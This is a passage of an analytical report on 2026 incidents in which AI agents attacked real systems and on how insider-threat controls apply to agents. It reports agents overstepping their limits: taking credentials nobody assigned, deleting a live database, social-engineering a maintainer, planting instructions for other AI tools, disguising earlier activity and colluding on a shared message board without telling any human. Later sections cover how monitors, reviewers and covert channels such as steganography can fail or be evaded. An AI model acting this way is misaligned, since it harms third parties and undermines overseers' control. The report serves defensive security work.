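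On 20 July the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' outside storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after its own break-in, which is how the companies realised they were investigating the same event. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

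OpenAI reports no effect on its customers or products, but it had to rebuild the cluster. It stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI says the expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

That would have helped only if the team had then acted. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly identified its source. OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts is probably a more relevant change. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

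### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

*Incident Report* (2026), from AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a security exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

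Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, about one in five, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates aren't reliable, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts it had set up, and later agents found and reused them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one long effort by a single agent.

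That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful, and planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools to pick up. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 mistook two developers for legitimate targets because keywords and internet address records happened to match.

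AISI found no lasting harm to anyone, but it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. The attempts failed because the maintainer was careful and because a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. None of the agents attacked AISI's systems or tried to leave the sandbox. They tried to get access that belonged to other people, mostly by persuasion. AISI's access controls could have blocked these attempts only by restricting what the agents did on the internet.

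The institute had decided to allow internet access when models were weaker, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that decision soon enough. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. In others, the agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed, so impossible tasks explain less of the misbehavior here than at OpenAI.

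The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Anthropic's review of old tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases where a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding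 between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built these tests and was also the firm behind the MegaCorp experiments.

| Model | How it reached a real organisation | What it took | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had the same name as a real website | Credentials, and access to several hundred rows of live data | Carried on in all four runs |
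| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | A security company's credentials, then access to more of its systems | Talked itself back into believing in the simulation |
| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | Access to one company's application | Stopped |

The operator had therefore granted internet access without knowing it, and the agents gained the rest of their access through basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic's own systems weren't involved. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

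Anthropic first called this closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had received false information about their surroundings. That explanation best fits the research model, which stopped by itself. It fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model recognised in every run that the system was real. It partly fits Mythos 5, which wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet must be fake, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026.

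At the end of August, Anthropic added two model failures to its explanation: biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also admitted that its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide spring effort to improve security had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

The search also missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to outside systems in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

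The Next Web argues that the problem lies in how companies outsource testing, rather than in four separate model failures, because all four incidents happened in one partner's tests. This explains how the agents came to be connected to the internet, but not why three models in the same position behaved so differently. That difference matters to any operator whose own configuration contains a mistake.

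### How much the test conditions explain

All three organisations had switched off filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. The tasks themselves were attacks, so a model that broke into the wrong system was still doing the kind of work it had been assigned. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did.

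In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. It found that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold, but it doesn't give the rate before or after.

The value of a hundredfold reduction depends on how many agents an operator runs and whether they can share what they find. Applied to the 700 agents in the attack, it would leave seven, and with so few, the message board might never have started. But a single agent found both the 14 credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. The reduction also applies to OpenAI's products as OpenAI sets them up. A company that connects a model to its own software, with its own short prompt, may get a smaller reduction.

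The May incidents are harder to attribute to the nature of the tests. The agent with the spreadsheet attacked the package store when it couldn't open its files, even though it wasn't taking a security test. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site and make it show a particular edit time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gained full control of the machine and changed the time from there. Both agents were in training and lacked the standing instructions a product would have, but their tasks were the kind an office might assign.

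### A deleted database in ordinary use

The best-documented case from ordinary work happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, and involved no hacking. Its developer, Jer Crane, gave a routine task to Cursor, a commercial coding tool that was running Claude Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to work in a staging environment, a practice copy kept apart from the live system. When a credential there didn't match, the agent looked for a fix without asking, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds.

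The operator had given the agent access to a practice copy of the system, but the agent used a key that nobody had assigned to it to get into the live system. This harmed PocketOS and its customers. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident register, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

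Calling this an attack would be misleading, because the agent seems to have guessed wrongly about what it was deleting. But it began like the incident at OpenAI, with a blocked task and a credential within reach. The defences that would have helped, such as a token that can't delete live data and backups that the same token can't touch, are also useful against a hostile insider. The filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off for their tests are meant to detect hacking, so they would probably not flag a valid request to delete a database.

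One case can't show how common such accidents are, and companies have little reason to publicise them. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls. Such duties apply only once a company knows what its agents have done, and Anthropic took until August to discover what one of its models had done in January.

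## Which security controls assume a human opponent

Companies already run programmes to stop people from doing harm with legitimate access, and some of the controls they use work just as well against an agent. For example, a payroll server with no route to the internet can't send out salary records, whether a person or an agent is logged in. Other controls work by deterring, observing or slowing down a person, and most of these are weaker against an agent.

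### How insider-threat programmes work

A standard reference on insider-risk programmes is the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), from CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. The guide defines an insider threat as the potential for an individual who has or had authorised access to critical assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. Apart from the word "individual", this fits an agent well. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. The damage may be indistinguishable,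 but the remedies are much less alike.

CERT's researchers have collected more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted an insider or found one liable. The cases include fraud, sabotage, espionage and theft of trade secrets. Gardner and colleagues derive 22 practices from these cases, which involve managers, lawyers and the personnel department as well as the IT staff. They recommend that a company check people before hiring them, give them clear rules, limit and monitor their access, and remove it when they leave. They also recommend watching for early signs of trouble, such as debts or anger over a missed bonus, and offering help before the person does anything harmful.

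Nobody has firm evidence that all of this works. The case collection leaves out insiders who were never caught, and Martin and Mercer say that many established personnel security practices have little empirical support.

In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris (2025) explains why insiders are hard to defend against. A large online service protects itself from its users with automatic rules that apply no matter what a user types. It can't restrict its own engineers as tightly, so it relies on human labour, such as having a colleague review each code change. This is feasible because there are few engineers and the company can dismiss one it catches testing the defences. Shlegeris expects AI agents that do engineers' work to need engineers' access but to be as numerous as users. Some readers replied that a company could get most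 of the benefit of these agents with much narrower access, which is probably right for many office tasks.

The controls in these programmes rest on different assumptions about people:

| Control | What it assumes about a person | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal and prosecution | Has something to lose | No penalty is known to deter it |
| Vetting | Past conduct says something about future conduct | It has no personal history, but the operator can test it |
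| Written policy | Will mostly follow a known rule | It follows rules often, but not reliably |
| Refusal message | Will take it as a signal to stop | It may look for another route |
| Baseline of normal behaviour | Has regular habits | Its habits may change with the task or the model version |
| Limited speed and attention | Gets tired, and does one thing at a time | Many copies can keep trying at once |
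| Second approver | Has separate judgement and interests | A copy shares the first agent's weaknesses |

### Dismissal and prosecution

Deterrence works on people who can foresee a penalty and want to avoid it. One network administrator in CERT's collection refused to hand over his employer's passwords, which locked a government body out of its main network for nearly two weeks. He was sentenced to four years in prison, and his example can deter other administrators. An agent has no salary or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer add that it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI meaningfully accountable, or who should be accountable in its place.

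Agents may not treat the end of a run as an employee treats dismissal. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to accept "permadeath", while a peer argued that its sacrifice could "save hundreds". This is weak evidence, since a model can produce dramatic language without having a settled attitude. Threats could also backfire, since the models in Anthropic's blackmail tests misbehaved after reading that they were about to be replaced.

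Dismissal also removes the offender. A company with 100 developers loses 1% of its team when it dismisses one, as a reader of Shlegeris pointed out. If 100 agents run on the same model and one misbehaves, replacing the model affects all of them. This is more disruptive than dismissing one developer, although a successful correction also reaches every copy.

Penalties still influence the people around the agent, such as an employee who must review its code before publishing it and remains responsible for that code. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate an AI insider, which could help against hijacking but not against a misaligned agent.

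Programmes for people also try to remove the motive for harm, but most of the warning signs they use, such as debt or resentment over a colleague's promotion, have no counterpart in an agent. The closest parallel is probably an agent that objects to its task, like those that interfered with the fictional research project in the experiments by Lynch and colleagues. Martin and Mercer speculate that telling a model it is a happy and loyal employee might make it more trustworthy, but they cite no test of this.

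### Vetting before hiring

Gardner and colleagues recommend checking an applicant's criminal convictions, credit, qualifications and past employment. But an arrest record barely separates saboteurs from everyone else. An earlier CERT study found that 30% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had previously been arrested, and a study of the general population found that 30% of US adults had been arrested by age 23.

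An agent has no criminal record, although its model may have a reputation. Martin and Mercer compare a model card, a developer's description of a model and its test results, to a CV. They also imagine a body such as AISI keeping records of wrongdoing by AI systems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI within about three weeks in the summer of 2026, so an operator could hardly solve the problem by choosing a developer with a clean record.

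Testing is a better substitute for vetting, since a model never tires of it. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, the chance of seeing this at least once in 3,000 independent tests is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Operators can put an AI model through 3,000 trial days, which no employer could do with a job applicant. Using the results to estimate how often the model will misbehave assumes that it behaves in tests as it does at work and that the tests include the situations that cause trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate showed that results from a familiar test can be misleading.

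Test results also go out of date. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned harmful after joining, and they describe a similar risk for AI when well-meaning developers keep modifying its instructions. A new model version is an even bigger change. An operator should therefore repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, much as Gardner and colleagues suggest new background checks for people who move into riskier jobs.

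### Written policy and refusal messages

A written policy prevents harm by people who don't know the rules. Some employees in CERT's collection took their work to a new job without realising that their old employer owned it, and were surprised to be arrested. Gardner and colleagues advise companies to explain each rule, enforce it consistently and attach proportionate consequences, because employees who feel unfairly treated may retaliate.

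Explaining the rule helps with agents too. Stating a limit reduced violations in ScopeBench, but every model still broke the rule in some runs. Fair enforcement and the prospect of punishment help get employees to follow a policy, but they probably add little with agents. Gardner and colleagues warn that even people can easily get round a division of duties that exists only in a policy. An operator should still write down the agent's limits, but shouldn't count them as a barrier in the threat model. After its own incident, AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

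Agents can also follow one rule while breaking another. Axios reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wouldn't delete or restart the company's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", but it kept using the access it had stolen. Agents sometimes asked each other what was allowed. An employee with the same doubts could ask a manager, and a good policy would name the manager to ask.

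A refusal message blocks a person's request and tells them that the company doesn't want them to do this. Most employees then stop, partly because a second attempt would look deliberate, but an agent may continue. In AISI's tests, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

Developers have good reason to keep some of this persistence, because a model trained to give up at the first obstacle would be much less useful. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes how Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas, with a person mostly telling it to keep going.

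The block still works if it covers every route. The refusal also gives the operator information, even when the agent ignores it. The program around the model can pause a run after, say, two refusals and ask a person to review it. A pause would irritate a clerk who mistyped a folder name, but it only delays an agent.

### Baselines of normal behaviour

A baseline is a record of what a person or network normally does, which makes unusual activity easier to notice. Gardner and colleagues describe a financial analyst who came to the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records. Over two years he took and sold more than two million records. His employer noticed the odd hours but thought he was hardworking. Comparing his downloads with other analysts' would probably have exposed him.

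This method assumes that people keep regular hours and use much the same files from week to week. The payroll agent, which sends one file to one bank each month, fits this assumption better than a clerk would. Baselines work less well for an agent that repairs software on Monday and analyses contracts on Tuesday, and a new model version can change the behaviour of every agent at once. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, published a sponsored post for the company QA that goes too far in claiming that agents disrupt every assumption behind traditional insider programmes, including regular behaviour.

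Comparison with peers is also less reliable for agents. Gardner and colleagues recommend comparing employees who have the same job, because a thief usually stands out. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so one taking part would have looked normal next to the others. Baselines, like AgentGuardian's trial period, also count any misconduct already under way as normal. If OpenAI had recorded normal use of its package store in June, the baseline would have included the agents' notes.

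Even a good detector has trouble when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

true alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100.

About 1% of the alarms are therefore real. If an analyst needs 15 minutes for each, checking them takes about 25 hours a day.

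The ratio of false alarms to real ones would be the same for employees if harm were equally rare among them. But a company of 200 people has only 200 employee-days to monitor each day, so it gets two false alarms a day and one harmful employee-day about every ten weeks. One person can check two alarms a day properly. Agents run so many more sessions that checking the same detector's alarms is a full-time job for several people, who will see a hundred harmless sessions for each harmful one and may start to expect the next to be harmless too.

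The detector would have to flag only about 0.01% of harmless sessions to produce one false alarm for each true one. The company could instead use a second detector of the same quality to check the sessions the first one flags, which would leave about one false alarm a day and still catch 98% of the harm. That works only if the second detector's mistakes are independent of the first's. The 99% figure is also likely to fall if the agent adapts to the detector, because the developers measured it on behaviour they already knew.

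### Limits of human speed and attention

Many defences work only because human attackers get tired or run out of time. A company might leave a minor flaw unfixed for a year because exploiting it would take weeks of tedious work. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed one step at a time, or are limited by attackers' attention and coordination.

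Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* estimates that an agent can try 500 approaches where a human attacker might test five. If each approach has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, then

five attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

500 attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since one good repair can defeat hundreds of them. Still, a weakness that was tolerable at five attempts may not be at 500. An article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, concludes that any defence must change if it "relies on attackers giving up after a few tries".

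Operators can replace a natural limit on attempts with an enforced one. A server that locks an account after five failures brings 500 attempts back down to five. The limit has to apply to all the operator's agents together, because 100 agents with five attempts each would again have 500. Rapid trial and error also produces many failures, which help the defender detect it if monitoring is automated.

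Human defenders have limits too, because they can review only a small share of what agents do. An agent that takes an action every five seconds takes 720 an hour. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action can judge 120 an hour, so checking everything one agent does would take six people. CyberScoop argues that human approval steps already slow defenders down in a race against faster attackers. Reviewers should therefore focus on actions that are hard to undo. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that, under Australia's guidance, people should likewise approve high-impact or sensitive actions.

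### Approval by a second party

The two-person rule prevents anyone from completing a sensitive task alone. For instance, two officials sign a large cheque, or one engineer reviews another's code. The rule catches mistakes, and Gardner and colleagues say that people are also less likely to do harm if they need someone else's cooperation. Looking for an accomplice is dangerous, because a colleague may refuse and report the request.

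It isn't a perfect defence against people. A clerk at a US driver-licensing office and three accomplices sold more than 1,000 fraudulent licences over five years. But they had to find each other and share the money. A reader of Shlegeris wrote that your accountant and your electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to enrich themselves at your expense, and that it would be much easier if they shared a brain. Agents that run on the same model come close to sharing one. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, and none reported the attack to a human.

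A copy makes a poor second reviewer even if the two agents never communicate. The chance that both reviewers miss a harmful request is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of those requests. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and repeats 80% of its misses, both miss 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%, so adding the second review reduces misses only from 10% to 8%.

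Adding more copies reduces misses only slowly. If each additional copy repeated 80% of the remaining misses, the company would need about eleven reviewers to match two independent ones. Even eleven is probably too few, since the requests that get past several copies are likely to be the ones that all copies misjudge.

The 80% is an assumption, but an operator can measure the real figure by giving both reviewers the same few hundred requests, some of them deliberately harmful, and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches. Testing each reviewer separately wouldn't show this, because both would score 90%.

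Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, much as colleagues notice one another's odd behaviour. This should reduce the overlap between models, though probably not to zero, because developers train them on much of the same text. A fixed rule can be more independent than another model. The payroll company could use a small program to reject any payment to an account number that changed in the past week, and no argument from the agent would affect the result.

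Model reviewers are still worth having. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks risky tool requests, on a set of runs from the Hugging Face incident. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewer, so the experiments provide little evidence of how it would perform against an agent that adapts after a rejection.

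A human second party, such as the maintainer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's tests, has the separate judgement and interests that the rule assumes. But AISI does not expect human vigilance to reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Do the fundamentals suffice?

Several organisations that studied the incidents of 2026 recommend mostly familiar measures. OpenAI writes that agent collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that narrow permissions, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever. AISI calls standard cyber hygiene the most effective response. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* agrees that basic security measures still decide the outcome, and Kaspersky found no novel techniques in the attack on Hugging Face. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* warns that inflated claims about such events distract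 defenders from what they should do first. Sophos, Kaspersky and Recorded Future sell conventional security products, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

In the incidents, agents used passwords that people had left in public, a credential that many jobs shared, and guessable logins. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI took control of a machine through a recently published flaw in its operating system. An ordinary security audit might have found any of these problems.

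But agents also found previously unknown flaws in the package store, for which no patch existed. OpenAI says that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It wants several independent controls for each objective, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. As in the calculation for two reviewers, a second barrier that runs the same software as the first adds little if one flaw opens both.

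Much of the disagreement arises because "fundamentals" can refer to two kinds of control. Isolation removes a route of attack, patching removes a flaw, and narrow permissions remove a right. These controls depend on the equipment working as designed, not on the opponent being afraid, tired or loyal. A capable agent tests that assumption harder than most people could, but the assumption is the same. Staff training, acceptable-use policies, code review by colleagues and manual sorting of alerts are just as familiar to security teams, but all depend partly on how people behave.

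For the payroll agent, which needs one database and one connection to a bank, the fundamentals are probably enough if the company applies them strictly. They leave more risks uncovered when an agent needs broad access to do its job. Companies have relied on vetting, loyalty and the fear of dismissal when human employees have such access. An operator who replaces the employee with an agent needs other safeguards.

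### What defenders can do with agents but not with people

An operator can put an agent in the same situation thousands of times, with a forgotten password or an open route planted nearby, and count how often the agent uses it. Employees would resent such tests and warn each other about them. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research systems continuously, because several unrelated changes can open a gap within days. The company is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task requires touching. A good decoy rarely raises a false alarm, so decoys partly avoid the problem of a hundred false alarms a day.

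Operators can also monitor agents more closely than employers can monitor staff. Gardner and colleagues caution employers not to read messages between staff and their doctors or lawyers, and warn that close surveillance damages morale. An operator can record everything an agent reads, writes and requests. As far as anyone knows, this doesn't invade the agent's privacy, but the records will contain customers' and employees' data that need protection.

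Pausing an agent is also much easier to justify than suspending a person. Suspending an employee over an alarm with a 1% chance of being real would be unfair and probably unlawful in many places. A 15-minute pause doesn't harm an agent, and it doesn't harm the operator if the task isn't urgent. The company with 10,000 daily sessions could therefore act on all of its roughly 100 alarms by pausing about 1% of its sessions. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt agents. OpenAI is working on tools that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

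Revoking an agent's access can in principle take effect immediately, but it has to cover every credential the agent made or found, as well as those it was given. Companies face the same problem when they dismiss employees. Gardner and colleagues describe a network engineer who created a remote-access token for a fictional employee before a retailer fired him. After leaving, he persuaded the IT department to activate the token, and months later he used it to delete company systems, which cost the retailer more than $200,000. The administrator accounts and the copied key that agents left behind at OpenAI posed a similar problem.

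A shutdown also has to reach every copy of the model. OpenAI reported that all work involving the affected model family had been shut down by 23 July, but it then found another version, which it stopped on 29 July. An operator needs an up-to-date list of its running agents and their credentials before it can rely on switching them off.

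## What can go wrong between agents

Splitting a job among several agents may not prevent leaks if the agents can pass information to each other. The complaints agent could leak customer records because it could both read them and send mail, so a company might give those two permissions to different agents. Suppose one agent reads the payroll and has no connection outside the company, while another posts news on the company's public website and can't open the payroll. If a third agent keeps a folder of shared notes where both can read and write, the first could copy payroll data into the folder and the second could publish it.

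A reviewer who checks each agent alone will pass all three, because none can publish a salary by itself. But the payroll agent can save a salary table in the folder, and the posting agent can read and publish it. Neither has to be hostile, since the payroll agent might keep its working notes in the folder and the posting agent might look there for something to write about.

### Combined reach

Together, the three agents can do something that none of them can do alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a way to calculate what a group of agents can do. An operator lists the abilities that matter and the rules by which they combine, where a rule (S, T) means that an agent or group with all the abilities in S can get those in T. The operator then starts with the abilities the group's members hold, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the resulting abilities, and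 repeats until no new ones appear.

For the payroll company, let *a* be copying the payroll into the folder, *b* be publishing what is in the folder, and *f* be publishing the salaries. The only rule is ({a, b}, {f}), so

reach({a}) = {a}

reach({b}) = {b}

reach({a, b}) = {a, b, f}.

Spera uses an example of this size to prove that a system of safe parts can be unsafe, and acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public collections. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. Joint dependencies are therefore common in ordinary work, but this figure doesn't measure how often they are harmful.

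A computer can quickly work out what a group of agents can reach together, even when the group is large. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) restates the problem in an established database language, partly so that changing a rule doesn't mean redoing the whole calculation. Writing the rules is harder, because the analysis will miss any path that depends on a rule nobody wrote. For example, before May 2026, few people would have listed OpenAI's package store as a way for agents to communicate.

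Agents can also combine skills. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with a weaker model whose safeguards no longer worked. Each model alone produced the requested vulnerable code in less than 3% of attempts. When the researchers split the work so that the capable model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, the pair succeeded in 43% of attempts. Two independent attempts at 3% each would succeed about 6% of the time, so most of the increase came from combining the models. However, a human attacker planned the split, and both models are now old.

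Agents can leak private information without communicating if someone else combines their answers. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage. For example, one agent may tell any employee that the monthly wage bill rose from £500,000 to £504,000, and another may tell them that Dana was the only person to join that month. If nobody else's pay changed, Dana earns £4,000 a month.

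### Secure parts that leak when joined

Security theorists found a less obvious version of this problem in the 1980s. Two systems can each pass a strict test for leaks and still leak once somebody connects them. This is harder to notice than the leak in the folder example, where anyone who looks at the folder can see the secret data. In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987), McCullough asked what happens when people connect systems that are already secure. He returned to the question in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

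The US Air Force report *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, 1996) describes a test of whether a user without clearance can learn anything about the secret messages that enter a system. The system passes if whatever that user sees is consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

System A receives and sends any number of secret messages. It then publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages it has handled. The announcement reveals nothing about the inputs, because A can change the count at any time by sending an extra secret message. System B works the same way, except that it stops when it receives "stop" from outside, and both systems pass the test.

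A and B can be connected so that each receives the other's secret messages and A's "stop" also stops B. Every message between them then adds one to both counts. If they exchange three messages and nothing else arrives, both announce "odd". If one secret message also reaches A from outside, A has handled four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd". Anyone who sees the two announcements differ knows that a secret message came in. This leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues point out that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

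*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property, restrictiveness, that still holds when systems are connected. In a restrictive system, a secret input must not change any part of the state that affects public behaviour. System B fails this test because a secret message just before "stop" changes what it announces. When two restrictive systems are connected, neither passes on any effect of a secret input that the other could reveal, so the joined system is restrictive too.

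Noninterference, a related property, still holds when parts are joined as long as there is no feedback, meaning that no part's output can come back and affect it. McCullough conjectured this, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it in *The composability of non-interference*. Agents that share a task usually answer each other, so they lose this guarantee.

Nobody knows how to prove that a language model is restrictive, but the theorem still offers a way to use one. Brackin and colleagues show that an unexamined program is harmless, in terms of disclosure, if it has a single security level, sends only to that level or higher, and receives only from that level or lower. The program around the model could enforce these limits, much as Bell's *-property would. The payroll agent could then write only to a folder that the posting agent can't read, so it couldn't tell the posting agent even the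 date of the next payday. The theorem covers only disclosure through the messages it models, so these limits wouldn't stop agents from deleting records together or signalling through delays.

### Six threats and a test for them

Irregular cites two surveys as having predicted the feedback loops in its experiments, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude. An operator often doesn't know an agent's goals, so a threat model is easier to write if it starts from what passes between agents.

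| Threat | What happens | Who has to misbehave first |
|---|---|---|
| Covert channel | Agents pass information along a path that was not designed for messages | Nobody |
| Collusion | Some agents coordinate against the purpose of the whole system | At least two agents |
| Escalation | Two agents keep pressing each other towards more extreme steps | Nobody |
| Spreading instructions | Agents act on a text and pass it on | One agent or an outsider |
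| False identities | One party appears as several, or as somebody else | One agent or an outsider |
| Misplaced trust in delegation | A request keeps its authority but loses its origin and purpose | Nobody |

A failure that a single agent would also have produced can easily be mistaken for one caused by interaction between agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, proposes removing the connection between the agents to see whether the failure disappears, shrinks or stays the same. If it stays the same, it comes from the individual agent. This test doesn't work for collusion, which can't exist without a relationship between agents, so a test for collusion has to keep the agents connected and change something else.

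Connections multiply quickly. If n agents can all read and write in the same place, the number of ordered pairs in which one can send to the other is n × (n − 1). Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board at OpenAI, which gives

1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 pairs.

According to Redwood Research, no pair of agents was meant to be able to communicate. The pairs that could all depended on one store, and giving the 1,200 agents read-only access to it would have prevented them from leaving each other notes there. Nobody could test every combination of agents for harmful behaviour, because 1,200 agents form more than 287 million possible groups of three.

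### Hidden messages

Covert channels between agents take two forms. Agents may leave messages in a shared service built for another purpose, as they did in the package store. They may also hide a message inside text they are allowed to send (steganography). If an agent can choose between two equally natural wordings in each sentence, each choice can carry one bit. A character drawn at random from a set of 64 holds 6 bits, so a random eight-character password holds 48 bits, and an ordinary-looking report of 48 sentences could carry it.

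Language models have some ability to send each other hidden messages. In work by Motwani and colleagues (described by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues), models with no explicit training in steganography did this while an equally capable model watched. Larger models did better, and models succeeded more often when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked.

In theory, closer monitoring may not reveal hidden messages between agents, because cryptographers have designed schemes in which text with a hidden message is statistically indistinguishable from text without one. Earlier schemes required the two sides to share a secret key beforehand or have another secure way to exchange keys, but a 2026 scheme by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir lets them create a key covertly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much harm undetected messages could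 do, which is close to Lampson's proposal to limit how much information leaks.

It is still conjecture that agents doing ordinary work would adopt schemes for sending undetectable messages without anyone building them in. The agents at OpenAI wrote their notes in plain English. An operator should therefore look first for shared places where agents can write. The possibility of undetectable messages is still a reason to keep highly sensitive data away from agents that can send text outside.

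### Collusion

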